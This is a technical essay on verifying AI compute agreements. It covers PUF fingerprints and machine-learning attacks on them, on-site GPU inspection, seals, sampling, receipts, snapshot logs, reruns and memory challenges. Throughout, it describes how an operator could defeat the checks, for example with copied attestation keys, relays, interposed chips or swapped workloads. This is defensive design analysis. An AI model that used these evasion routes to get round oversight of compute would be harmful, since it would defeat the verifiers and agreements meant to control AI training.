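Nobody can manufacture a copy of a PUF, but software may be able to predict its responses. O could run such software beside any landmark, so it would have the same effect as a copied key.

This problem is almost as old as electronic PUFs, which researchers introduced in 2002. In a common early design, the arbiter PUF, the challenge sets a chain of switches, a signal races along two paths through them, and the response records which path was faster. Each switch adds a nearly fixed delay, so the result depends on a simple sum of the delays. A learning program trained on enough challenges and responses can estimate the delays and predict the response to a new challenge.

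*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) explains how researchers measure the danger. They train a model on *n* recorded pairs and test it on new challenges. For a PUF with one-bit responses, guessing is right about half the time, so they look at how far the model's accuracy rises above 0.5. They should also report how many pairs the model needed to reach a chosen accuracy *τ*:

*n*_break = the smallest *n* for which accuracy(*n*) ≥ *τ*

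An attacker may be able to model two PUFs with 95 percent accuracy, but the PUFs offer very different protection if one model requires a thousand challenge-response pairs and the other a billion.

Rührmair and colleagues established machine learning as a central threat to PUFs in 2010. Designers responded with more complicated circuits, and attackers found ways to model many of those too. For example, a 2018 paper presented the "interpose PUF" as secure against the best machine-learning attacks of the time, and a later paper introduced a new strategy for modelling it. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) cites both. According to *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, neural networks have since modelled several supposedly harder variants of the arbiter PUF, with fewer samples and at larger sizes than before. These attacks show that a design's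 complexity is weak evidence of its security, though not that every PUF is predictable. Researchers are still working out how to determine the limits of a design's security.

These attacks target small circuits with simple responses, so they do not transfer directly to Tee and Happel's race, where hundreds of thousands of tiny delays may influence which thread reaches the counter first and the response is a long list instead of one bit. But O would have advantages over the attackers in most PUF research. It owns the chip and can run the program on it about 30,000 times a day to collect training data. It can also run each new seed on another H200 near the landmark, which may reproduce the part of the fingerprint that all H200s share, so the model might only have to predict the differences. O also doesn't need a perfect answer, because the landmark tolerates noise.

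A small set of challenges would save O the trouble of building a model. Laor and colleagues calculate that five-step programs built from ten mathematical operations, together with all the shorter ones, give

10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,110

challenges. At one per second, recording every response would take about 31 hours. That might stop a thief who has only brief contact with a victim's computer, but O could leave its own GPU running over a weekend. Laor and colleagues note that longer programs would quickly increase the number, though they have not tested how well different programs identify a device. Tee and Happel's seeds can be drawn from a much larger range, so O would have to predict the responses instead of storing them all.

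Tee and Happel have not tested their function against a model. They expect that showing it to be secure would take repeated attempts to break it, preferably with the manufacturer's inside knowledge of the GPU. Meanwhile, they suggest developing many different functions, so that an operator who had defeated the known ones would still risk facing an unfamiliar one in the next challenge. But a landmark can check a response only if it has an earlier one from the same chip, so the verifier would have to enrol the reserve functions before sale and keep them secret for years, or send inspectors to enrol them on the chip later.

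## Physical inspection

An inspector who visits a data centre can supply evidence that remote checks cannot. She can see which chip is in a server and report that responses signed with a certain key come from that chip. Without a visit, the verifier relies on a registry that someone else filled in, a network delay that narrows the chip's location only to a region, or a fingerprint that identifies the chip but not its place in a rack. In Parno's logic, the inspector is the trusted person who says which security chip is in which computer.

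An error at this stage affects later checks. *Summary* (2026), a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes three goals for verifying an agreement on AI: tracking where the chips are, checking that the tracked chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of AI models. The training check covers only tracked chips, so if the registry links a key to the wrong machine, the check will examine the wrong machine too.

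### A visit, step by step

Suppose operator O has declared 10,000 GPUs at one site, and the registry gives a rack position and a public key for each. A visit could go as follows:

1. O signs the full list and hands it over. Only then does the inspector draw a position at random, and she goes straight there with one of O's technicians.
2. She photographs the server and checks any seals from an earlier visit. The technician shuts the server down and opens it.
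3. She reads the markings on the GPU and its circuit board and compares them with the list.
4. She connects her own instrument to the GPU by the shortest path the hardware allows.
5. The instrument sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed attestation.
6. She checks the signature with the public key that the registry gives for this position. A valid signature from any other genuine GPU counts as a failure.
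7. The instrument takes a fingerprint of the GPU, and she compares it with the earlier record.
8. She seals the unit, photographs the seal and notes its number.

O must sign the list first because it could otherwise correct an entry after hearing which position the inspector had drawn. The draw itself also needs some care. If O supplied the random number, it could steer her to an honest GPU. If she chose alone, O might suspect her of picking the machines with the most valuable secrets. The two sides can instead each choose a number, exchange hashes of the numbers, and then reveal them. With *r*ᴵ from the inspector and *r*ᴼ from the operator, the position is

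(*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴼ) mod 10,000

Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so one honest participant is enough to make the result random. A side that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its number, so refusal should count as a failed inspection.

### Getting an answer from the object itself

The challenge is the hardest step to do properly because a data-centre GPU has no equivalent of the dedicated port that Parno wanted. If the inspector plugs a laptop into the server, her nonce passes through O's motherboard, firmware, operating system and driver before it reaches the GPU. Any of these could forward the nonce to compliant machine A in another room and return A's answer, so she might get no reply from the GPU in front of her.

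Unplugging the server from the network stops an ordinary relay, but not a radio that O has hidden on the motherboard or software that holds a copied key.

A stronger method is to move the GPU to a test computer the inspector brings, inside a container that blocks radio signals. This is fairly easy if the GPU is on a plug-in card. Many large AI servers instead mount their GPUs as modules on a shared board, so the inspector would need a matching board with its own power and cooling. The module, which holds the GPU, its memory, and the components that supply it with power, is then the only equipment left from O.

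A fingerprint that is too slow for a location check can still be useful here, because nothing inside the container can relay the challenge outside.

O could pass even this test by adding a small chip to the module, between the connector and the GPU, that signs challenges with a key copied from another GPU. The signature would match the registry even though the module's own GPU has a different key. The inspector might find the extra chip by comparing images of the module with images of a known good one. A fingerprint could also expose the substitution if the verifier has one on record from the GPU whose key was copied.

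If O has copied a key and left the original GPU in its declared place, an inspector may find nothing wrong, because the markings, key and fingerprint are all correct while O uses the copy to answer challenges elsewhere. The inspector can look for attack equipment, such as the device that the TEE.fail attack needs at the memory slots. According to Sakurai, the Battering RAM attack needs one too. But O can remove the device once it has the key. A visit can establish that this chip answers challenges with the key, but not that nothing else does.

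Markings are weaker evidence than keys. Smugglers already relabel AI chips, and a workshop can grind off an engraved serial number and engrave another. The marking on the chip itself may also be under a heat sink, and removing the heat sink disturbs the material that carries heat away from the chip. The inspector should use the printed number to look up the chip's device identifier in the manufacturer's records, then compare it with the identifier in the signed attestation. O can easily print a new label, but changing the identifier in a valid attestation requires the signing key. This check works only if the manufacturer recorded which identifier belongs with which printed number.

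### Enrolment at the factory and on site

The inspector can compare a chip with the registry only if someone has already enrolled it by recording its key, serial number and perhaps a fingerprint. Enrolment can happen at the factory or the data centre.

The manufacturer can record many fingerprint responses at the factory, where the chip passes through test equipment anyway and O has not yet had a chance to open it or interfere with the recording. But the manufacturer cannot know which rack the chip will end up in, or whether it will reach its buyer. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, list untrusted supply chains among the main difficulties with security features in AI chips, especially for an agreement between the United States and China. Either country would hesitate to rely on records from the other's chipmakers.

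On-site enrolment can include GPUs that left the factory years ago, and the inspector sees where each one is. But O has the chip before the first visit, and if O has already copied the key, the inspector will enrol a key that exists in two places. Without a factory record, she also cannot tell whether this is the GPU that the manufacturer sold under that serial number.

The chip could replace its key during the visit, which would make earlier copies useless. Sakurai suggests that an organisation use Intel's SGX Factory Reset when it installs a server, to clear information that someone could later use to forge attestations. On Nvidia's GPUs, the attestation key depends on a permanent identity key and the firmware measurements, so installing new firmware in front of the inspector should produce a new attestation key. This would not help if O had extracted the identity key, since O could then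 calculate every later attestation key.

Fingerprints take longer to enrol than keys. With Tee and Happel's program, recording 50 seeds at eight runs each would take about 19 minutes:

50 × 8 × 2.9 seconds = 1,160 seconds

That would be enough for 50 remote checks before the next visit. Enrolling a GPU for years of daily checks is practical only in a factory.

Doing both is probably best. The factory record shows which key and fingerprint the GPU had before O received it, and the visit shows where that GPU is now. Existing schemes mostly omit the visit. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, according to Sakurai, the owner collects an identifier from each machine and signs a certificate for it. AMD offers registered cloud providers a signing key that marks a report as coming from one of their machines. Both schemes let a customer check who owns the processor, but they are of little use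 to a verifier who is inspecting that owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to an inspection because its registrations are witnessed.

### Apple's checks before certification

Apple combines documented factory and on-site checks for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The user's device encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it. Before sending anything, the device needs evidence that those servers' keys belong to unaltered hardware.

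Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's introduction to the system, describes the following sequence:

1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of each server's components and photographs them at high resolution.
2. Apple seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server arrives at the data centre, Apple checks it again. Several teams compare data from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process.
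4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a unique identifier in the server's security processor.
5. A user's device refuses to send data to any server whose certificate it cannot validate.

An Apple server receives its certificate only after passing the second check, so a server that disappears on the way never gets one. An ordinary endorsement certificate leaves the factory with the chip and remains valid even if someone intercepts the shipment and modifies the server. A chip registry could follow Apple's process by keeping each new GPU's key inactive until an inspector has seen the GPU installed.

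Apple does not assume that these checks catch everything. Its threat model includes a skilled attacker who has physical access to a server and can defeat some of its hardware protections. The inspections are meant to make large-scale attacks of this kind expensive and easy to notice. To limit smaller attacks, each device encrypts its request for only a subset of the servers, and the system that chooses the subset has no information identifying the user. An attacker who breaks into one server can therefore read only a small share of requests and cannot choose which users they come from.

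This is a useful model for AI agreements, which may also be able to tolerate a few compromised machines. However, Apple designs the servers, checks them and issues their certificates. It is trying to convince users that it has protected them from attackers and its own staff. If Apple were the party under inspection, the verifier would want its own inspectors to take the photographs and make the comparisons, rather than have a single observer watch Apple's teams do it.

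In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to hardware that it neither makes nor houses. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced Google's part in the project in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. The project runs on Google Cloud servers with Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and no entry can be removed or changed without leaving evidence. If a compromised component could leak user data, its software attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

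If an attestation requires signatures from two vendors, one stolen key is not enough to forge it. But the two signatures could still come from different servers, as the mix-and-match attack on processors and TPMs demonstrates. The ledger's accuracy also depends on the first entry for each machine, because a false entry stays in an append-only record. Apple said it would phase in the protections during a preview over the summer, so its announcement is not evidence of how the complete system performs.

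### How many chips to check

Inspecting all 10,000 GPUs would be slow, so the inspector checks a random sample. Call a GPU wrongly bound if the key registered for its position does not belong to it. If *D* of *N* declared GPUs are wrongly bound and the inspector checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − [(*N* − *D*)/*N*] × [(*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] × … × [(*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

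The product is the chance that every GPU in the sample is honest. The first GPU is honest with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, and each further fraction accounts for the honest GPUs already checked. For a site with 10,000 GPUs, the results are:

| Wrongly bound GPUs | Chance of finding one in 30 checks | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | Almost 100% | 29 |
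| 100 | 26% | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 3% | 26% | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 9,500 |

Sampling therefore detects large violations well but often misses small ones. How much this matters depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so ten misplaced GPUs would hardly affect their result. A rule that limits training runs to 16 GPUs would require far more checks.

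When wrongly bound GPUs are a small share *f* of a large fleet, a verifier needs roughly 3/*f* checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. That number hardly depends on the size of the fleet, but the same share of a larger fleet contains more GPUs. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. In a fleet of that size, 300 checks would probably reveal a violation involving 1 percent of the GPUs, or 40,000. To detect 1,000 misplaced GPUs, the verifier would need about 12,000 checks, spread over many sites.

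When wrongly bound GPUs are grouped in a few servers, testing one GPU in each of many servers is more likely to find them than testing every GPU in a few servers. Suppose a site has 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, and the wrongly bound GPUs fill 13 of the servers. Testing every GPU in 38 random servers takes 304 checks and has about a 33 percent chance of reaching one of the 13. Testing one GPU in each of 300 random servers raises the chance to about 97 percent. The inspector has to open many more servers, but O gains nothing by grouping the wrongly bound GPUs together.

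These figures assume that the inspector recognises every wrongly bound GPU she tests. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding at least one of 100 wrongly bound GPUs in 300 checks falls from 95 to about 78 percent. If O can make them pass the test every time, for example with a copied key and a hidden chip in each module, she will find none, however many GPUs she checks.

Correctly bound GPUs can also fail the test. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent, the upper end of Tee and Happel's confidence interval, a sample of 300 would produce four or five failures even if O had done nothing wrong. If 100 GPUs at the site were wrongly bound, they would add only three more on average. During a visit, the inspector can immediately retest a GPU that fails and examine it under a microscope if it fails again. A remote verifier has to rely on O to repeat the test.

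Several small visits can replace a large one. If ten GPUs remain wrongly bound, ten visits of 300 checks each would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, provided each visit uses a new random sample. More visits will not find undeclared chips, because the inspector samples only from the declared list.

### Seals and tags

The inspector's finding is true when she leaves, but O could swap the GPU an hour later, so something has to keep the GPU tied to its place until the next visit.

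A seal lets an inspector see afterwards that something has been opened. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material, has long used small metal seals that close a wire loop around a container. Inspectors record a unique pattern of marks inside each seal before installing it, then check the marks against that record when they remove it. Other seals use a loop of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and light shining through the rest forms a pattern that the inspector can photograph.

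A seal on a server has to cover every way in. A wire across the lid is useless if O can unscrew the back panel. The seal also needs features that O cannot reproduce, or O could break it and install a copy.

A unique tag, by contrast, identifies an object so that an inspector can recognise it later, wherever it is. New START, the 2010 nuclear weapons treaty between the United States and Russia, gave every covered missile and heavy bomber a unique number that inspectors could read during visits. Because numbers can be copied, American weapons laboratories had already developed tags made of clear resin with tiny reflective particles. The particles settle at random, so lighting them from several angles produces a set of reflections that would be extremely hard to reproduce.

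An inspector could put such a tag across the joint between a GPU module's circuit board and the part that covers the chip. She would test the key once, then record the key and the tag together. On later visits, a quick photograph would show that this was the same module and that nobody had separated the two parts. Baker and colleagues suggest hard-to-spoof unique identifiers as a supplement to inspections that follow random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. They would exempt small users. They expect chips already in use to be a problem, though inspectors might be able to establish retroactively where many of them are and who owns them.

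Sakurai mentions tamper-evident radio beacons as one kind of evidence that the Proof of Cloud Alliance can require. A verifier can read a beacon without opening the server, but an attacker can relay the beacon's reply, as with a contactless card. The verifier would therefore need to time the reply or see the beacon in person.

A team of vulnerability assessors at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, examined hundreds of seal designs and found that one practised person with simple tools could defeat most of them in minutes. Expensive electronic seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. The team often recommended better training for the people who checked the seals, since many attacks left traces that an inspector who knew where to look could find. A verifier should therefore treat an intact seal as moderate evidence and retest some sealed GPUs on each visit.

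Routine repairs would give O a chance to swap in GPUs of its choice. If 1 percent of GPUs need replacing each month, a site with 10,000 would have a legitimate reason to break about 100 seals a month. O could be required to keep each broken seal and failed GPU for the next inspection, but the location of each replacement would be unverified until an inspector had tested it.

### Enclosures and cameras

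A tamper-evident enclosure protects more than a seal can because it surrounds the equipment, and it shows damage if someone opens it. Baker and colleagues propose using such enclosures for the monitoring devices that would be attached to AI chips, and routinely inspecting a random sample. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for GPUs.

A tamper-responding enclosure reacts to tampering even when no inspector is present. A typical design wraps the electronics in a fine mesh of wires, which a battery-powered circuit monitors continuously. Drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical properties, which causes the circuit to erase a secret key. Banks use these enclosures for the devices that store their encryption keys.

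For a GPU server, the enclosure could hold its own key *k*ᴱ and sign each attestation that leaves through its only data cable:

Sign(*k*ᴱ, *n* ‖ GPU report)

If somebody opened the enclosure, it would erase *k*ᴱ and could no longer sign. A valid signature on a fresh nonce would therefore indicate that the enclosure had stayed closed since the inspector last saw it. The processor, TPM and GPUs inside would also stay together, which would prevent O from combining evidence from different servers. The inspector could put a timing device in the same enclosure to keep O from moving the device. She would first have to check that the server had no radio or other cable through which it could reach a distant GPU.

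Nobody has yet shown that this would work for AI servers. A single high-end GPU can produce several hundred watts of heat, so the enclosure needs large openings for air or pipes for liquid, and an attacker could try to get in through any of them. A faulty sensor could erase the key of an honest server and take eight expensive GPUs out of service. Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem. They also discuss a more ambitious version, a tamper-proof server that refuses to run prohibited workloads. This would let the verifier enforce rules as well as check them, which creates a risk of abuse.

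Funders have begun to support related research. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, a family of proposals whose earlier versions emphasised tamper-proof servers of this kind. In 2025, funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for mechanisms built into hardware, not all of them for verification.

In 2008, researchers at the University of Cambridge got past the tamper protection of two widely used, certified card-payment terminals, in one case with a bent paper clip. The protection surrounded the parts that stored secret keys but left the connection to the customer's card exposed. A GPU enclosure could have the same fault if it protected the chip but left O in control of the path between the GPU and the outside.

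Cameras can cover what seals and enclosures miss. Baker and colleagues note that data centres already have security cameras, and that the IAEA uses tamper-evident ones that inspectors check on site. A camera in the aisle would record a technician carrying out a GPU, and O would have to explain it. But a camera records only the outside of a server, and O could try to replay an old recording or show the verifier a similar aisle elsewhere. To guard against replay, the verifier can place a small light near the racks and have it flash in response to a fresh nonce. O could still relay the flashes to a light in the other aisle, so the camera and the light need seals too. Baker and colleagues class cameras as a supplement, among measures that are too limited to complete any part of the verification or that a determined operator could get around.

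### Cost, secrecy and consent

The main cost of inspection is labour. If a team needs an hour to remove, test, seal and reinstall a GPU, 300 checks take 300 hours, or seven and a half days for five teams working eight hours a day. If only ten GPUs were wrongly bound, the same teams would need about 65 days for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Reading a tag or seal might take two minutes, so one team could check 300 in ten hours. A sensible plan is to run the full test on a small random sample and read the tags or seals on a much larger one.

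Physical inspection takes up little of a site's computing time. Shutting down 300 eight-GPU servers for an hour each loses 2,400 GPU-hours, about 0.03 percent of what a site with 10,000 GPUs can provide in a month. The loss is greater if a training run has to stop whenever one of its servers is missing. I would also worry about damage. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for a single H100, and a site would be reluctant to readmit an inspector who broke one.

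Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. An inspector walking through a data centre can see how O has connected its machines, how much power they use and who makes the other equipment. If she brings her own instrument, O has to consider whether the instrument could copy a model or leave malicious software behind. Baker and colleagues refer to decades of nuclear inspections in which representatives of the inspected state accompanied the inspectors at all times. For monitoring devices, they propose simple, open designs that both sides have examined, and physical scans to check that the devices match the designs. The same approach could work for test computers. The inspector could bring several identical ones and let O choose some at random to take apart.

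O can protect a model by shutting down the server and removing its storage before the inspector touches the GPU, since the test needs neither a running server nor its storage. The results also need protection, because a registry of keys and rack positions could help an enemy plan an attack or estimate a country's computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run confidential computations. Such a data centre could also compare fingerprints and images and give each side only the result.

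Rezabek and colleagues suggest another way to limit what a remote verifier learns. A machine could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, to prove that its processor is on an approved list without disclosing which cloud it is in. This may be ideal for a customer. But a verifier checking O would still need a way to notice when the same processor is used repeatedly, because otherwise a single inspected machine could supply the proofs for many others.

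An inspection can't start until O lets the inspector in. A sales contract or a treaty can require O to allow visits, but neither can physically force it to. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusal to cooperate can itself be presumed to indicate a violation, and they suggest that an AI agreement could define refusal as a breach of procedure. O's agreement also depends on who sends the inspectors. An operator may fear espionage less from an international body than from a rival state, though Baker and colleagues expect such a body to take longer to set up and to lack a major power's intelligence resources. They mention a compromise in which a national office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Such an office could also hire them to conduct inspections.

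Evasion can be riskier for O when it involves staff, because any of them could report it. Moving 100 GPUs before a visit and returning them afterwards requires technicians, drivers and someone to alter the maintenance records. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews partly because these can expose attempts to defeat technical checks.

The agreement also has to set how much notice O receives. A week would be enough to bring GPUs back from another site, and a few hours might be enough if that site is nearby. Inspectors could arrive with little warning and ask O to stop all deliveries and removals while they work. O will have legitimate reasons to hold inspectors at the entrance, such as identity checks and safety briefings, so the agreement needs to set a maximum delay, after which the visit counts as refused.

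## Tying the work to the attested chip

Suppose every earlier check has succeeded. An inspector has found machine A in its declared rack, nobody has moved it since, and its attestation key has never left the chip. Operator O can still run a harmless job on A and train the model of concern on machine B.

O can use this arrangement to lie in two ways. It can present B's model as A's work, perhaps because a rule allows training only on monitored chips with approved data and B used unapproved data. Or it can keep B's model secret and claim that A's harmless job is its only work. Evidence that ties work to a chip can expose a false claim about where a declared model came from, but a verifier has nothing to check if O never declares the model.

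### Why encryption stops helping

Cloud customers rarely face this problem, because they bring their own data. A customer encrypts the data so that only the attested TEE can read it, so a correct answer shows that the TEE handled the job. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this extends to GPUs, which release their session keys only after their attestation passes. Data stays encrypted on the links between the processor and the GPUs. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the encrypted link slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7 percent and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all.

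An operator (O) under inspection supplies its own data, so it can encrypt one copy for the attested chip (A) and give another to a second chip (B). A's TEE will protect its copy, but B can still train on the other. The verifier could send A a secret test, but a correct answer would show only that A had processed the test. Channel binding has the same limit because it ties a connection to A but doesn't tie the rest of O's work to A.

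### Signed outputs and checkpoints

A more direct approach is for the attested program to sign what it produces. In training, the natural thing to sign is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and the other values needed to resume. A receipt for one stretch of training could have this form:

*r*ᵢ = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *P* ‖ H(*W*ᵢ) ‖ H(*D*ᵢ) ‖ H(*W*ᵢ₊₁))

Here *k* is a key the chip has attested, *n* is the verifier's nonce and *P* is the measurement of the program. *W*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ₊₁ are the checkpoints at the start and end, and *D*ᵢ is the data used between them. The verifier checks each signature and program, and confirms that each receipt starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. It then hashes the model O presented and compares the hash with the last receipt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes separate processors beside AI chips to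 issue receipts of this kind.

If B trained the model, O has no such chain of receipts from A, provided that the program on A signs only results it calculated itself. If the program also signs checkpoints that arrive from outside, O can send it B's work to sign. The verifier therefore has to examine how the program works before approving its hash.

Older GPUs have no TEE, and the usual workaround ties the work less firmly to a particular chip. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a TEE in the main processor holds the model and records the evidence. An untrusted GPU does the heavy calculations, and the TEE recomputes a random sample of them. These checks give an auditor confidence in the result, but they don't show which GPU did the heavy calculations, so it could have been B's.

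Large training runs add another difficulty because many chips contribute to each checkpoint. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster that mixes compliant chips with malicious ones, which exchange data without logging it. A malicious processor could also give a compliant chip unlogged instructions. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips refuse to work with any chip that lacks a certificate signed by the verifier.

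Hashing takes time too. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that hashing reduced the speed of a training run built for complete auditing by about 5 percent on one server and 22 percent on six. A scheme that hashed less often should slow training less.

### Logging the chip's activity

Receipts cover only the work that O asks the chip to sign. To find out what else A did, the verifier needs a log that O cannot switch off. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made an early and detailed proposal for one:

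1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly interrupts the job and copies the part of the model held in the chip's memory. Shavit calls this copy a weight snapshot. The timing must be random, or O could swap in other weights just before each snapshot.
2. The firmware hashes the snapshot. It stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work.
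3. O keeps the snapshot itself, along with a transcript of the training run that produced it.
4. An inspector later reads the hashes from a random sample of chips and asks O to account for each one.

The log can be sparse and still catch a large run. Shavit's example uses an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. A hidden job that occupies *x* chips for one day then leaves no snapshot with probability

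*e*^(−0.1*x*)

With ten chips, the job goes undetected 37 percent of the time, and with 100 chips about once in 20,000 attempts, if the verifier reads every chip's log. Reading only a sample takes less work but misses more. Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year.

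This design left several problems open. The firmware needs the location of the weights in memory. Baker and colleagues suggest that O declare it when loading a job, but the verifier would then have to check the declaration. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell such jobs from training. Some chips would need an exemption, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that O allowed the verifier to monitor.

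### Watching from outside the chip

A verifier that does not trust the firmware can measure the chip from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. He recorded the GPU while it was idle and running inference (using a trained model), and fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector checked the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when the pattern stopped resembling the declared work.

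On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 short bursts of training in work declared as inference. The detector caught all 188 that he could score, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was idle for most of that time. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

The reference recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson left a type of declared work out of them, the detector usually sounded an alarm almost continuously, so the verifier would notice the mistake. When he mixed in a small amount of training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. The verifier therefore has to watch the recordings being made and later test the detector with known training. With recordings from only one day, the detector also wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same type of inference on other days.

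Kimpson used one small model on one GPU and did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it. Even a perfect detector would show only that a chip was doing the type of work O had declared, so if A is running its harmless job, the current will look as expected.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put the log at the edge of the data centre. Taps on every cable hash all the data that enters or leaves, while O keeps the data itself. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. O must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and tells the verifier only whether it matches. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of hitting at least one:

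1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

O and the verifier don't need to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters let O see everything sent to the verifier, so O can confirm that only hashes leave the site. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar combination of network taps, repeated computation and physical monitoring.

Such a log ties work to a site instead of a chip. It doesn't directly prevent a hidden job inside the data centre, but it makes the results hard to take out. To use B's model on the declared machines, O would have to bring the weights in past the taps and account for them. This all depends on inspectors ensuring there is no unmonitored cable or radio. O also has to store the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and expect a small team of engineers could build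 a demonstration device in a few months.

### Rerunning part of the work

A log of hashes is useful only if the verifier can find out what work lies behind them. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so Shavit proposed repeating short segments, an idea from earlier research called Proof-of-Learning. Several systems from 2026 follow the same sequence:

1. O saves checkpoints during training and records the data and settings used between them.
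2. O commits to the complete record by publishing a hash that covers all of it.
3. A public source of randomness then selects some segments. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses the first value that a public randomness service issues after O has sealed the record.
4. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with O's next checkpoint.

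The commitment must come before the draw, because O could otherwise prepare only the segments it knew the verifier would check. *OVIG* (2026) also requires this order. Storage can be expensive, since one checkpoint of a large model may be terabytes in size. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces this cost by drawing segments after each pass through the training data, so that O can delete the other checkpoints from that pass.

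The comparison has to allow for small differences. Computers round the results of additions, and GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two honest runs gradually drift apart. If *W* is O's checkpoint and *W*′ is the verifier's result, the verifier accepts when

‖*W* − *W*′‖ < *ε*

for some small distance *ε*. A tight limit rejects honest work, while a loose one gives O room to cheat. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that a failed comparison does not come with an explanation, so O can blame a fault. *OPEN-1B* avoids the problem by fixing the order of every operation, which makes a rerun match exactly. The price is slower communication. On six servers, combining the results from different GPUs took 3.5 times as long as with Nvidia's standard software.

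Forged records are a harder problem. Researchers have found ways to fool the original Proof-of-Learning checks. Shavit's verifier faces a stronger opponent, because O knows the true record and may use more compute on a forgery than on the training. Shavit suggests that O commit to its data and settings before training starts and generate the initial weights from a short random seed. He leaves open whether any method can be both efficient and provably hard to fool.

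O may not want to show the verifier its model or data. Shavit proposes doing the reruns on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is about customers who pay a company to adapt the company's private model. Its reruns take place inside a processor's TEE, and the customer receives only the verdict.

Rerunning shows that the recorded steps lead to the claimed model, but not which machine first carried them out. O could swap the roles and have B do the declared training while A works on something forbidden. The record would be genuine and every segment would pass. Exact reproducibility doesn't help, because A and B would produce identical results and the verifier couldn't tell which of them did the training.

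Shavit closes much of this gap by combining the two methods. The hashes in A's log must match weights in the record, so A must have held those weights when the firmware took its snapshots. O could try to copy the weights from B to A throughout the run, but that would need a fast connection, and the copies would take up memory that A needed for the forbidden job.

### Filling the memory

The verifier can also limit what a chip can do by occupying its memory. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested this on an Nvidia H100. They loaded a 60-gigabyte block of random data into the GPU's memory and sent challenges at unpredictable times. Each challenge contained fresh nonces, and the GPU had to answer with a hash that required reading the block in an unpredictable order. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the block was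 in the host computer's memory instead.

They then ran language models beside the block. A 48-gigabyte model did not fit in the remaining space on the 96-gigabyte GPU, so part of the block moved to the host's memory, which caused a detectable delay. Smaller models did fit, so a hidden job of up to about 36 gigabytes could also fit.

The challenges used little power and hardly slowed the permitted work, but they took up most of the memory, which a large training run would need. Another H100 could answer in A's place, since a relay between cities takes much less than 350 milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues did not measure error rates, and they describe the results as indicators of what a GPU is doing, not proof.

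A more thorough version fills everything. The engineering firm Amodo Design is developing such a memory wipe, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The verifier sends a short seed, and the machine expands it into a vast set of values, each of which depends on earlier ones:

*L*(*v*) = H(*v* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*ⱼ))

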